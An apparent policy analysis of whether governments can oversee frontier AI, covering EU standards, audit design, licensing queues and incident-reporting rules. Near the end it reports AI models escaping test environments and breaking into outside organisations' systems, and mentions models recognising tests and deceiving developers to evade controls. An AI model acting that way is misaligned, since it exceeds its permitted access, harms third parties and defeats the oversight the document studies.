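Neither the United States nor Britain has a binding standard for how much risk from frontier models is acceptable. The US agency CAISI has drafted guidelines for automated evaluations, but they cover how to test well rather than what level of risk to accept. The EU's code of practice asks developers to define levels of risk and justify which ones they accept. The AI Office can therefore fault a company fairly easily for breaking its own criteria, but would find it harder to show that those criteria were too loose.

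For high-risk AI systems, the EU relies on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. Companies that follow them are presumed to comply with the law. The standards also help inspectors. For example, the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and without a standard an official has to argue about what that means for a particular product.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, to write these standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 the two bodies set up a small group to finish the most delayed drafts and agreed to publish standards straight after a successful public consultation, without the usual final vote. The first of the main drafts, on quality management, went out for consultation at the end of that month. The two bodies aimed to have the standards available around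 the end of 2026.

The standards were delayed for several reasons. Drafting began more than a year before the AI Act became law, so the committees were working from a text that could still change. They could not adopt existing international standards as they were, because those deal mainly with risks to the organisation using AI, while the AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Hundreds of experts from different countries and industries, most of them employed elsewhere, had to agree. The Commission must also assess each finished standard and publish its reference before companies get the legal benefit of following it.

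The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter* asked the Commission to postpone the high-risk rules because most of the standards would not be ready in time. An industry group has an interest in a later date, but legislators accepted that the standards were late. According to Lawfare, the Commission originally wanted to tie the start of the duties to when the standards were ready. The final law fixed the dates instead, so if the committees are late again, national authorities will have to enforce the rules without the standards.

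A larger budget for the Bundesnetzagentur wouldn't speed up these committees, but paying more experts to draft full-time might. The AI Office can audit a frontier model before the committees finish, because developers can rely on the code of practice in the meantime.

### Making the developer act

If the European Commission requests a fix, using the powers described on its *Article 93* page, officials have to check whether it works. This requires rerunning many of the tests with much the same staff and computers, and the new version may have faults the old one lacked.

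CAISI and AISI can't issue orders, but informal follow-up can be very fast. In 2025 CAISI found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. A formal order would probably have taken months. But the fix took little work, and OpenAI agreed that it was needed. Voluntary follow-up would be much harder to get if the fix meant delaying a major launch by several months.

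### Would it be enough to check a sample?

An authority doesn't have to repeat all of a developer's work to check its claims. Tax offices examine only a small share of returns, and financial auditors check a selection of transactions. The AI Office could likewise check a few claims thoroughly and rely on the threat of a large fine to deter developers from misstating the others.

Existing laws partly support such checks by penalizing false or misleading claims. In the EU, a developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the rules on models. California's frontier law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for these companies.

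Checking a sample works best where there are many similar claims. If five of a developer's 100 claims are false, an authority that checks ten at random has about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the five, and it would have to check 45 to raise the chance to 95%. It can do better by picking the claims that look suspicious. But the case for releasing a model may rest on one or two claims, for example that it can't give much help to somebody building a biological weapon. The authority should check those every time and sample the rest, such as security records. This would save a lot of work, but the authority would still need biologists and engineers for the most important tests.

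To deter a false claim, the fine also has to outweigh what the company gains from it. The EU caps the fine at 3% of turnover, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion faces at most €600 million. If it thinks the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the expected fine is at most €60 million, and a delayed launch could easily cost more. Damage to its reputation would also deter it, perhaps more than the fine.

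A developer's report can also describe its tests accurately and still underestimate the danger, if the testers gave up too early or the model recognised the test. An authority would then have no false statement to punish, and repeating the same test would probably give the same wrong answer. It needs its own tests that the developer hasn't seen, and people who can keep inventing new ones. In 2025 the AI Office advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outside specialists to help it assess dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

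## Can private auditors do the checking?

The AI Office already pays outside specialists to help with its tests. Several governments are considering going further and having private firms do the whole audit while officials supervise the firms. The idea appeals to governments with little money and few engineers, partly because the developer usually pays for the audit.

Governments that rely on private auditors still have to supervise them. Officials have to decide who may audit, what an auditor must examine and what counts as failing. They have to repeat some audits to check whether the reports are true, withdraw permission from auditors who do bad work, and act when an honest report reveals a problem. If nobody repeats any audits, the authorities may learn about a bad one only after a collapse, as German officials did with Wirecard.

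### The White House Accord

The largest test of outside auditing in AI is about to begin without any supervisor. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document under which companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

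- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from breaking into other systems, as some had recently done during tests.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
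- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and sees that the company deals with the problems.

In early December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the Accord's first dates. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before any audit is done.

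The auditors will also start a month before the minimum standards are due. Those standards are internal, so an auditor may only be checking whether a company follows rules it wrote itself. That can still be useful, since companies break their own rules, but it won't show whether the rules are strict enough.

Nobody in government checks the auditors. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then reports favourably on them. An auditor could also agree to a narrow scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of auditors' work. Her firm sells accredited AI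 audits, so it would probably gain from such rules, but the gap is real. Another auditor asks for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), partly because careless auditors can otherwise undercut careful ones.

Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. One clear advantage of the Accord over legislation is speed. If the companies keep to the dates, all six will have outside auditors about three months after signing.

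### Plans to license the auditors

Several proposals would have a public authority oversee the auditors. The draft Great American AI Act of June would require frontier developers to get audits from independent verification organisations. CAISI's director would license and supervise these organisations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, large developers would need an audit twice a year, and the verifiers would get a liability shield.

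The liability shield is a questionable trade-off. Firms may refuse to audit frontier models if one missed danger could bankrupt them. But fear of a lawsuit is one of the main reasons auditors are careful, and if the law removes it, CAISI itself would have to make sure they are careful. On its present budget, it would struggle to do that while also running its own tests.

Newer federal bills rely more on the government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the June draft, according to a summary by ML Strategies, included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development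 of AI models.

The sponsors of two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, said in June that they would amend them to work together on standards for independent assessments (MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems*, 2026). Fathom had backed SB 813 as part of a campaign for voluntary testing panels, under which companies that proved they met safety standards would get some legal immunity (Axios' *Bill spotlight*, 2025). Illinois, by contrast, has made audits compulsory.

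Evaluators have asked for stricter terms. In September more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want evaluators to control what they publish and to refuse payment that depends on their findings. They also want frontier companies not to own or govern an evaluator, or do other significant business with one. Finally, they want companies to use several evaluators and let them say where they disagree.

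These terms would stop a company from paying for a particular result, but the company could still choose a lenient evaluator and not rehire a strict one. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, addresses this more directly. It calls for a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims now rest on tests by the companies or by vendors they select.

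### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether such changes work comes from factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court required polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state's environmental regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, which is how most AI audits work now.

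Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator for two years on 473 plants in the areas around Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned 233 of the plants at random to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

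1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could no longer choose.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a negotiated payment from the plant.
3. Independent technical staff went back to a random selection of the plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the second team.

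Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors roughly knew the true pollution levels and were hiding them.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully only at the plants under the new one. Their skills and equipment were the same in both places, so a lack of competence can't explain the false reports.

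Plants in the new system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. (A standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from one another.) The average effect is modest, but most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off, and it generally reserved these penalties for extreme cases.

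In a companion experiment by Duflo and her colleagues, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the regulator doubled its inspections at a random selection of plants, but compliance improved only slightly. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random, and they found fewer extreme violators than the ones its officials chose themselves. This matters for governments that are short of staff, because better incentives for private auditors seem to have done more than doubling official inspections did in the same state under the same regulator.

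In the audit experiment, the researchers introduced most of the changes as a package, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed. They helped run the scheme, and an overstretched regulator might run it less carefully. A plant's emissions are also much easier to measure than a model's dangers.

### Boeing checks Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let people outside the agency do some of its certification work, because it could never employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. For decades it appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers, who reported to the FAA on this work. Rules from 2005 let it instead authorise a whole unit inside a company, and the company chose and managed the unit's members. The FAA authorised such a unit at Boeing in 2009.

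The unit helped certify the 737 MAX, whose new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Investigators found several causes on the government's side. In a 2021 report, the Transportation Department's inspector general described weaknesses in how the FAA certified the aircraft and delegated the work. About 45 people in the FAA's local office oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500. Boeing had presented MCAS as a small addition to an existing system. It later gave MCAS much more power to move the aircraft's tail, but key FAA engineers did not know about that change when they reviewed the aircraft's safety. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had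 deceived the FAA about the software.

The House transportation committee's final report of September 2020 cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees, including some who acted for the FAA. Of those who acted for the FAA and responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the FAA's technical experts. A larger FAA office would have helped with the missing information, but probably less with managers who overruled its staff.

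Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual members of such units, and companies may not interfere with their work. The FAA also began to inspect each new 737 MAX itself before delivery, and let Boeing resume part of that job only in autumn 2025. So an authority can take back a delegated job, but only if it still has people who can do it.

Boeing's unit was part of the company, so the case is a better warning about the Accord's internal teams than about independent firms. But independent firms that depend on a few large clients may face similar pressure, and EY audited Wirecard poorly despite being formally independent.

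### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the first laws anywhere to require outside audits of AI. Employers who use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the software. Since July 2023, the city has been able to fine employers who break these rules.

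The audit is simple. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that the software selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected most often. If a program passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the employer only has to publish the ratios.

Few employers have posted audit reports. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports (from fewer than 5% of the employers) and 13 notices telling candidates about the hiring software.

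The other 95% may not have broken the law. It covers only software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and each employer judges whether its software does. An employer without an audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. An employer with a poor ratio also has a good reason not to publish it, because a rejected applicant could cite it in a discrimination case.

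In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, operators failed to send 75% of them to the right place. The department had checked 32 employers and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff checked the same employers and found at least 17 potential cases.

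Department officials acknowledged that they lacked technical expertise, and they had not used the city's technology office, which had some. But someone without engineering training could have found most of these cases by reading the companies' websites carefully and asking questions. Complaints were unlikely to replace that work, because applicants seldom know that software has rejected them. Fines start at no more than $500, so even an employer that expected an inspection might not have worried much.

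### Conditions for delegating

The table compares the arrangements. Gujarat's new system differs from the others in how auditors were chosen and paid, and in what happened after the audit.

| | Gujarat, new system | Boeing before the crashes | New York City | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the checker | Random assignment | Boeing | Employer | AI company |
| Who pays | Central pool, fixed fee | Boeing | Usually the employer or software vendor | AI company |
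| Who repeats the checks | Independent technical staff | About 45 FAA staff, for part of the work | Nobody routinely | Nobody |
| Standard | Legal pollution limits | Federal safety rules | None to fail | Companies' own internal standards |
| Result of a bad report | Possible closure | FAA can refuse approval | None under this law | The company decides |

Changing who pays and who chooses would be fairly easy in AI. Developers could pay a levy into a pool that an authority or a clearinghouse uses to hire the auditors. Companies would reasonably object that strangers might leak their secrets, though they already let evaluators in by agreement. Random assignment is harder, because it works only if several firms can do the same job. Few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, and most of them probably know the developers well. The authority might have to rotate a short list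 of auditors instead.

A public body also has to repeat some audits, which a government with almost no capacity could not do. If the six companies in the Accord each had two audits a year, as the June draft would require of large developers, there would be only 12 to check. At 20 working days each, one team could repeat the main tests of all 12 in slightly more than a year. Britain's AISI could easily spare such a team, and CAISI probably could if it got the budget the administration has requested. With so few audits, it would make sense to check every one.

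A standard for judging auditors is harder to set for AI than it was in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument, and a large difference between the readings was evidence of lying. Two honest teams that test the same AI model may get different results because one found a better way around its safeguards. If an authority paid auditors for agreeing with its own tests, as in Gujarat's second year, they might only learn to copy its methods. Paying them for finding faults that its own testers missed would work better.

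The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, writes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably capture what assessors want to measure. Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the ability to check AI systems is not keeping up with what they can do. He wants standard testing tools that anyone can use. Public tools would help officials judge an auditor's work, although developers could train their models to do well on any test they had seen.

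For now, governments could delegate the more factual questions with some confidence, such as whether a company ran the tests it described, secured its model's weights and fixed the faults its staff reported. Auditors have decades of experience with this kind of work in cybersecurity and finance. But they can't settle whether a model is safe enough to release until someone with public authority has said how much risk is acceptable.

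## Can governments license AI models without long delays?

Under a licensing law, a public authority decides how much risk from a model is acceptable, and the developer waits for the decision. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. A few months later Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an independent body to do this. Congress acted on neither proposal, but in 2026 policymakers debated licensing again, and this time several AI companies asked for something close to it.

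### What officials would approve

On 30 November, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would have to test frontier models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its release, and even its training or internal use. After building a much more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. An agency could lengthen the wait.

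Amodei had asked for part of this in June. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he compared AI with cars, airplanes and drugs, and said the government should block or reverse the release of models that fell short of high safety standards. His November outline is looser than drug approval. It reads more like a power to stop a model than a requirement to get permission first.

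The Ban Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, then require developers to get federal approval before deploying advanced systems (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Developers would also have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*).

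| Proposal | Models covered | What it would do | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Frontier models | Compulsory testing; government may block training, internal use or release | An agency still to be chosen |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Government may block release; company may go to court | Undecided |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Compulsory government testing before release | Energy Department |
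| Ban Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | "Advanced" AI, as the department defines it | Permits for development; approval before deployment | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |

Republican and Democratic leaders have also discussed letting the government block unsafe models. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the Senate talks, and the main fight was over who would run the safety tests, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The Risk Evaluation Act, also from Hawley and Blumenthal, would force developers to submit models to the government before putting them on the market, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. Developers who didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, and the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the testing programme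 (Legisletter, *S. 2938*), which is very little time to hire testers.

An understaffed authority would be more likely to delay models under the Sanders bill than under Amodei's plan or the approach discussed in the Senate talks, because only the Sanders bill requires a permit, which keeps a model off the market until officials approve it. Under the other two, officials would be more likely to miss a problem.

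None of this is law, and the Sanders bill would lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will have the majority in the next one, but it is unclear how many moderates would vote for the bill, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

### Objections from both sides

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would set rules that big companies can afford and startups can't. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that large labs can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that companies making many small custom models can't.

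Sacks had attacked an earlier Anthropic proposal in October, a draft bill that treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but said the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

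His point about the threshold is a good one. As chips improve, more companies will be able to afford 10²⁵ operations, and each company above the threshold would add to the authority's work. The Risk Evaluation Act's threshold is ten times as high. The Sanders bill lets the department move the threshold as the technology advances, which would help officials control their caseload. But a high threshold would exempt smaller models, and safety advocates point out that people can download these and strip out their safeguards.

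Safety advocates had the opposite objection to the Anthropic draft, arguing that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. It would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Anthropic agreed to revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). A thinly staffed authority would struggle most with a test like the draft's, because it would have to predict a disaster's size well enough to persuade a judge.

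Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power to block but doubts that any procedure can remove the contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. The industry is also divided. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite a report that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg privately told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

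### Why a busy office is a slow one

People who object to licensing usually worry about waiting, and a simple formula from the mathematics of queues explains why waits can grow so suddenly:

Average time in the system, in years = 1 / (reviews the office can complete per year − applications per year)

Suppose an office can complete 50 reviews a year and gets 40 applications. The average time from application to decision is 1/10 of a year, or about 5 weeks. If applications rise to 48, the average is half a year, or 26 weeks. So 20% more applications make the average wait five times as long, even though the office can still keep up. If applications stay at 40 but a few reviewers resign and capacity falls to 45, the average doubles to about 10 weeks.

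Licensing delays build up because applications don't arrive evenly. Reviewers can't use a quiet month to get ahead on applications that nobody has sent yet, and work piles up in busy months. An office with plenty of spare capacity clears the backlog quickly, but one working near its limit takes a long time.

The formula assumes that applications arrive at random and that reviews vary randomly in length, with many short ones and a few very long ones. It treats the office as one team working on one case at a time. It also assumes that applicants don't give up and that the rates of application and review stay the same for years. The office has to be able to review applications faster than they arrive, or the backlog keeps growing.

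Waits at real offices could be shorter or longer than this. If every review took the same time, the 26-week average would fall by about half. If ten teams worked in parallel and each took ten weeks per case, the office could still complete about 50 reviews a year, but applicants would wait ten weeks on average even with nobody ahead of them. The 26 weeks is also a long-run average, and with spare capacity for only two reviews a year, a queue takes decades to settle at that average. A new office with no backlog would therefore have shorter waits for some years, and one that inherited a backlog would have longer ones.

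An office that answers quickly therefore needs reviewers who sometimes have nothing urgent to do. This makes the office look underused, which is hard to defend in a budget negotiation.

### Medical devices in the European Union

In the EU, notified bodies certify most medical devices that carry more than a low risk. After a French company, PIP, sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone, the EU adopted a stricter regulation in 2017, which applied from May 2021. It required manufacturers to provide better evidence and every notified body to reapply for authorisation. Only about 20 of the more than 50 bodies that had worked under the old rules were authorised by the start date.

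So the EU had increased the work per device while cutting the number of reviewers. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications, and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Certification typically took 13 to 18 months. More than 20,000 older certificates were due to expire by May 2024, and the notified bodies expected to issue only about 7,000 new ones by then. In March 2023 legislators extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskier devices and the end of 2028 for the rest.

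Manufacturers also contributed to the delays. They had put off applying, and notified bodies complained that many applications were incomplete. But the EU had also toughened its supervision of these private checkers, and the immediate effect was that there were fewer of them. Critics of the White House Accord want tougher supervision of AI auditors too. A government that plans to do this would be wise to authorise auditors well before companies have to hire them.

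### Tall buildings in England

Britain created the Building Safety Regulator in response to the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017. Since October 2023, the regulator has had to approve the design of any new residential block in England of at least 18 metres or seven storeys before construction can start. It has 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight for work on an existing one.

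The regulator missed these targets by a wide margin. In its first year it received roughly 1,000 applications and approved about 150. By mid-2025 developers of new buildings were typically waiting around nine months. The regulator assembled a separate team of building inspectors, fire officers and structural engineers for each case, and borrowed many of them from councils and fire services that were also short of these specialists. It said that most applications failed to show that the building would comply. Developers replied that nobody had told them clearly what to submit.

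Much of the queue had little to do with new towers. Renovating a bathroom could need the same kind of approval if it affected the building's fire protection, and these small jobs competed for the same specialists. Sacks's warning about small AI companies applies here. A licensing law that covers too much also makes serious cases wait behind trivial ones.

In June 2025 the government appointed new leaders, promised more than 100 extra staff and set up a unit with in-house engineers for new buildings. Decisions were faster by the end of that year. In January 2026 the regulator left the Health and Safety Executive and became a separate body. The government kept the 12-week target but changed the staff, the process and the management within a few months, so it is hard to say which change helped most.

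### Advanced chips

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive goods, including the most advanced AI chips. Under a 1995 executive order, the government has 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. For a long time BIS was much faster than that. In fiscal year 2023 it handled about 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days, partly because most were fairly routine, and refused around 2% of them.

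The system became much slower in 2025. Reuters reported in August that thousands of applications had stalled, in what one official called the longest backlog in more than 30 years. BIS had lost experienced staff, but politics also slowed it. In April the government had told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed for that market. Nvidia said in July that officials had promised licences, but BIS issued the first ones only in August, after the company's chief executive had met President Trump. Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

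Having more engineers at BIS would hardly have shortened that wait, because the delay was over whether the president wanted the sale. In January 2026 the bureau said it would consider exports of certain more powerful chips to China case by case, and required an independent laboratory in the United States to test them. Congress also gave the bureau a larger budget for 2026.

The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's newest models rested on the same kind of power. Officials had published no criteria or application procedure, so the next company doesn't know what it would have to prove.

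| | Medical device notified bodies | Building Safety Regulator | Chip export licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target time | No general deadline | 12 weeks for new buildings, 8 for existing ones | 90 days |
| Actual time | 13 to 18 months in 2022 | About nine months for new buildings in mid-2025 | 38 days on average for all goods in 2023; several months for the H20 in 2025 |
| Reviewers | About 20 bodies in 2021, 36 in late 2022, around 50 by 2025 | Teams borrowed case by case, then more in-house | A few hundred staff for the whole bureau; departures in 2025 |
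| Later change | Deadlines moved to 2027 and 2028 | New leaders, more staff, separate body | Case-by-case rule for some chips; larger budget |

### Notified bodies for AI

The AI Act probably has few or no notified bodies yet, because most member states were late in naming the authorities that authorise them. The Commission's public database listed none through 2025.

For AI inside medical devices, the Act relies on the notified bodies that already certify the devices, and they must show that they are competent to assess the AI too. The 50 or so bodies that fell behind on medical devices will therefore have to start checking AI requirements in August 2028, and the last of the postponed device certificates come due at the end of that year. The Commission's omnibus proposal included a simpler application for bodies that already certify other products. This should increase the number of approved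 reviewers, but it won't give a specialist in hip implants the skills to assess a machine-learning system.

### Few applicants, difficult reviews

The small number of developers would be a large advantage for frontier licensing. Suppose the six companies in the White House Accord each submit four models a year, and a team of testers needs 20 working days per model, so it can test about 11 a year. With three teams, the queue formula for parallel teams gives an average time from application to the end of testing of about eight weeks, including five weeks of tests. If applications rose from 24 to 30 a year, the average would rise to 19 weeks, but a fourth team would cut it to about six.

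If each team has ten people, a fourth team would cost roughly $3.5 million a year, at IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee. The authority could cover this with fees that would be trivial for companies of this size. Finding the people would be harder, because three such teams would take most of the technical staff that CAISI probably has.

These numbers cover only testing, and the waits for it would probably be longer than the formula suggests. Officials would have to invent some of the tests for a new frontier model, whereas a building inspector can check a design against existing regulations. One surprising result could occupy a team for months. Applications would also arrive in clusters rather than at random, because companies hurry to answer a rival's launch. An authority might get four models in the same fortnight after a quiet spring.

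A licence also has to cover changes to a model. Developers update their models often, and if each update needed a new decision, applications could multiply and a company that found a security flaw would have to wait for permission to fix it. Governments could avoid this by letting developers make small changes and report them afterwards, but the Building Safety Regulator's experience suggests deciding what counts as small before the law takes effect.

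Competition would put heavy pressure on the reviewers. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and any company waiting for a license would make the same argument to ministers. A statutory deadline might only make officials rush, as some of the drug-approval studies suggest. The law could instead approve a model automatically when officials run out of time, as German law does for real-world tests of high-risk AI systems. An overloaded authority would then cause no delay, but it would license models it hadn't examined.

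Some people welcome delay. Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day waiting period would put off AI that can fully automate AI research by only about two months, and would like a longer delay. But companies can plan for a fixed waiting period, which applies equally to all of them. A queue delays whoever happens to apply at a busy time, including a careful developer with a fairly harmless model.

The waiting period could also help solve the capacity problem. Officials could review a new model during the 60 to 90 days when its developer can't use it to build the next one anyway. A five-week review would fit, and a ten-week one would fit into 90 days but not 60. If the developer could sell the model during the review, the review would cost it nothing, but customers would be using a model that officials hadn't finished checking. If it had to delay the release too, it would lose sales. Officials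 would also need to check that the developer was waiting, which probably means having evaluators inside the company.

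## Can governments respond to AI incidents?

Requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model would not have prevented the most serious AI incidents of 2026, because they happened while developers were running their own tests. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests. Governments needed to find out what had happened, whether it could happen again and who else was at risk, and they depended on the companies for most of the answers.

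### What developers have to report

| Rules | What developers must report | Deadline | Recipient | What the recipient must then do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (in practice from December 2027) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | Take appropriate measures within seven days; national authorities also tell the Commission |
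| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible fixes | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No fixed duty; the Office may request information, evaluate the model or order measures |
| California | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to the police or another suitable authority | Review the report; publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
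| New York and Illinois | Same definition as California | New York: 72 hours, from January 2027 | New York: AI office in the Department of Financial Services; Illinois: a state agency | New York: publish annual reports |
| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to AI; general duties, such as reporting personal data breaches | 72 hours for data breaches | ICO for data breaches; AISI only by agreement | No AI-specific duty |

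The deadlines are short, but they start only once a company decides that an event is reportable. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains how little the American state laws cover. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe. A California Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a state would almost certainly hear about a disaster of that size without a reporting law.

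The fourth kind, which doesn't require harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company may have to investigate for weeks before it knows whether all these conditions are met. Arnold and Llerena object that it makes little sense to require these answers before a report, because states need the reports to get them.

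Even compulsory reports can be very short, because the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. California may pass a report on to the federal government or other agencies, but the report is exempt from the state's public records law. The state must also give the public a way to report incidents, according to the digest of *SB 53*, California's frontier-model law. However, people outside a company would rarely know about an incident inside it.

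The EU's rules for general-purpose models probably go further. The AI Act leaves the deadlines vague, but the code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. It then requires updates and a final report, so officials don't have to rely on a single early summary.

### The summer of 2026

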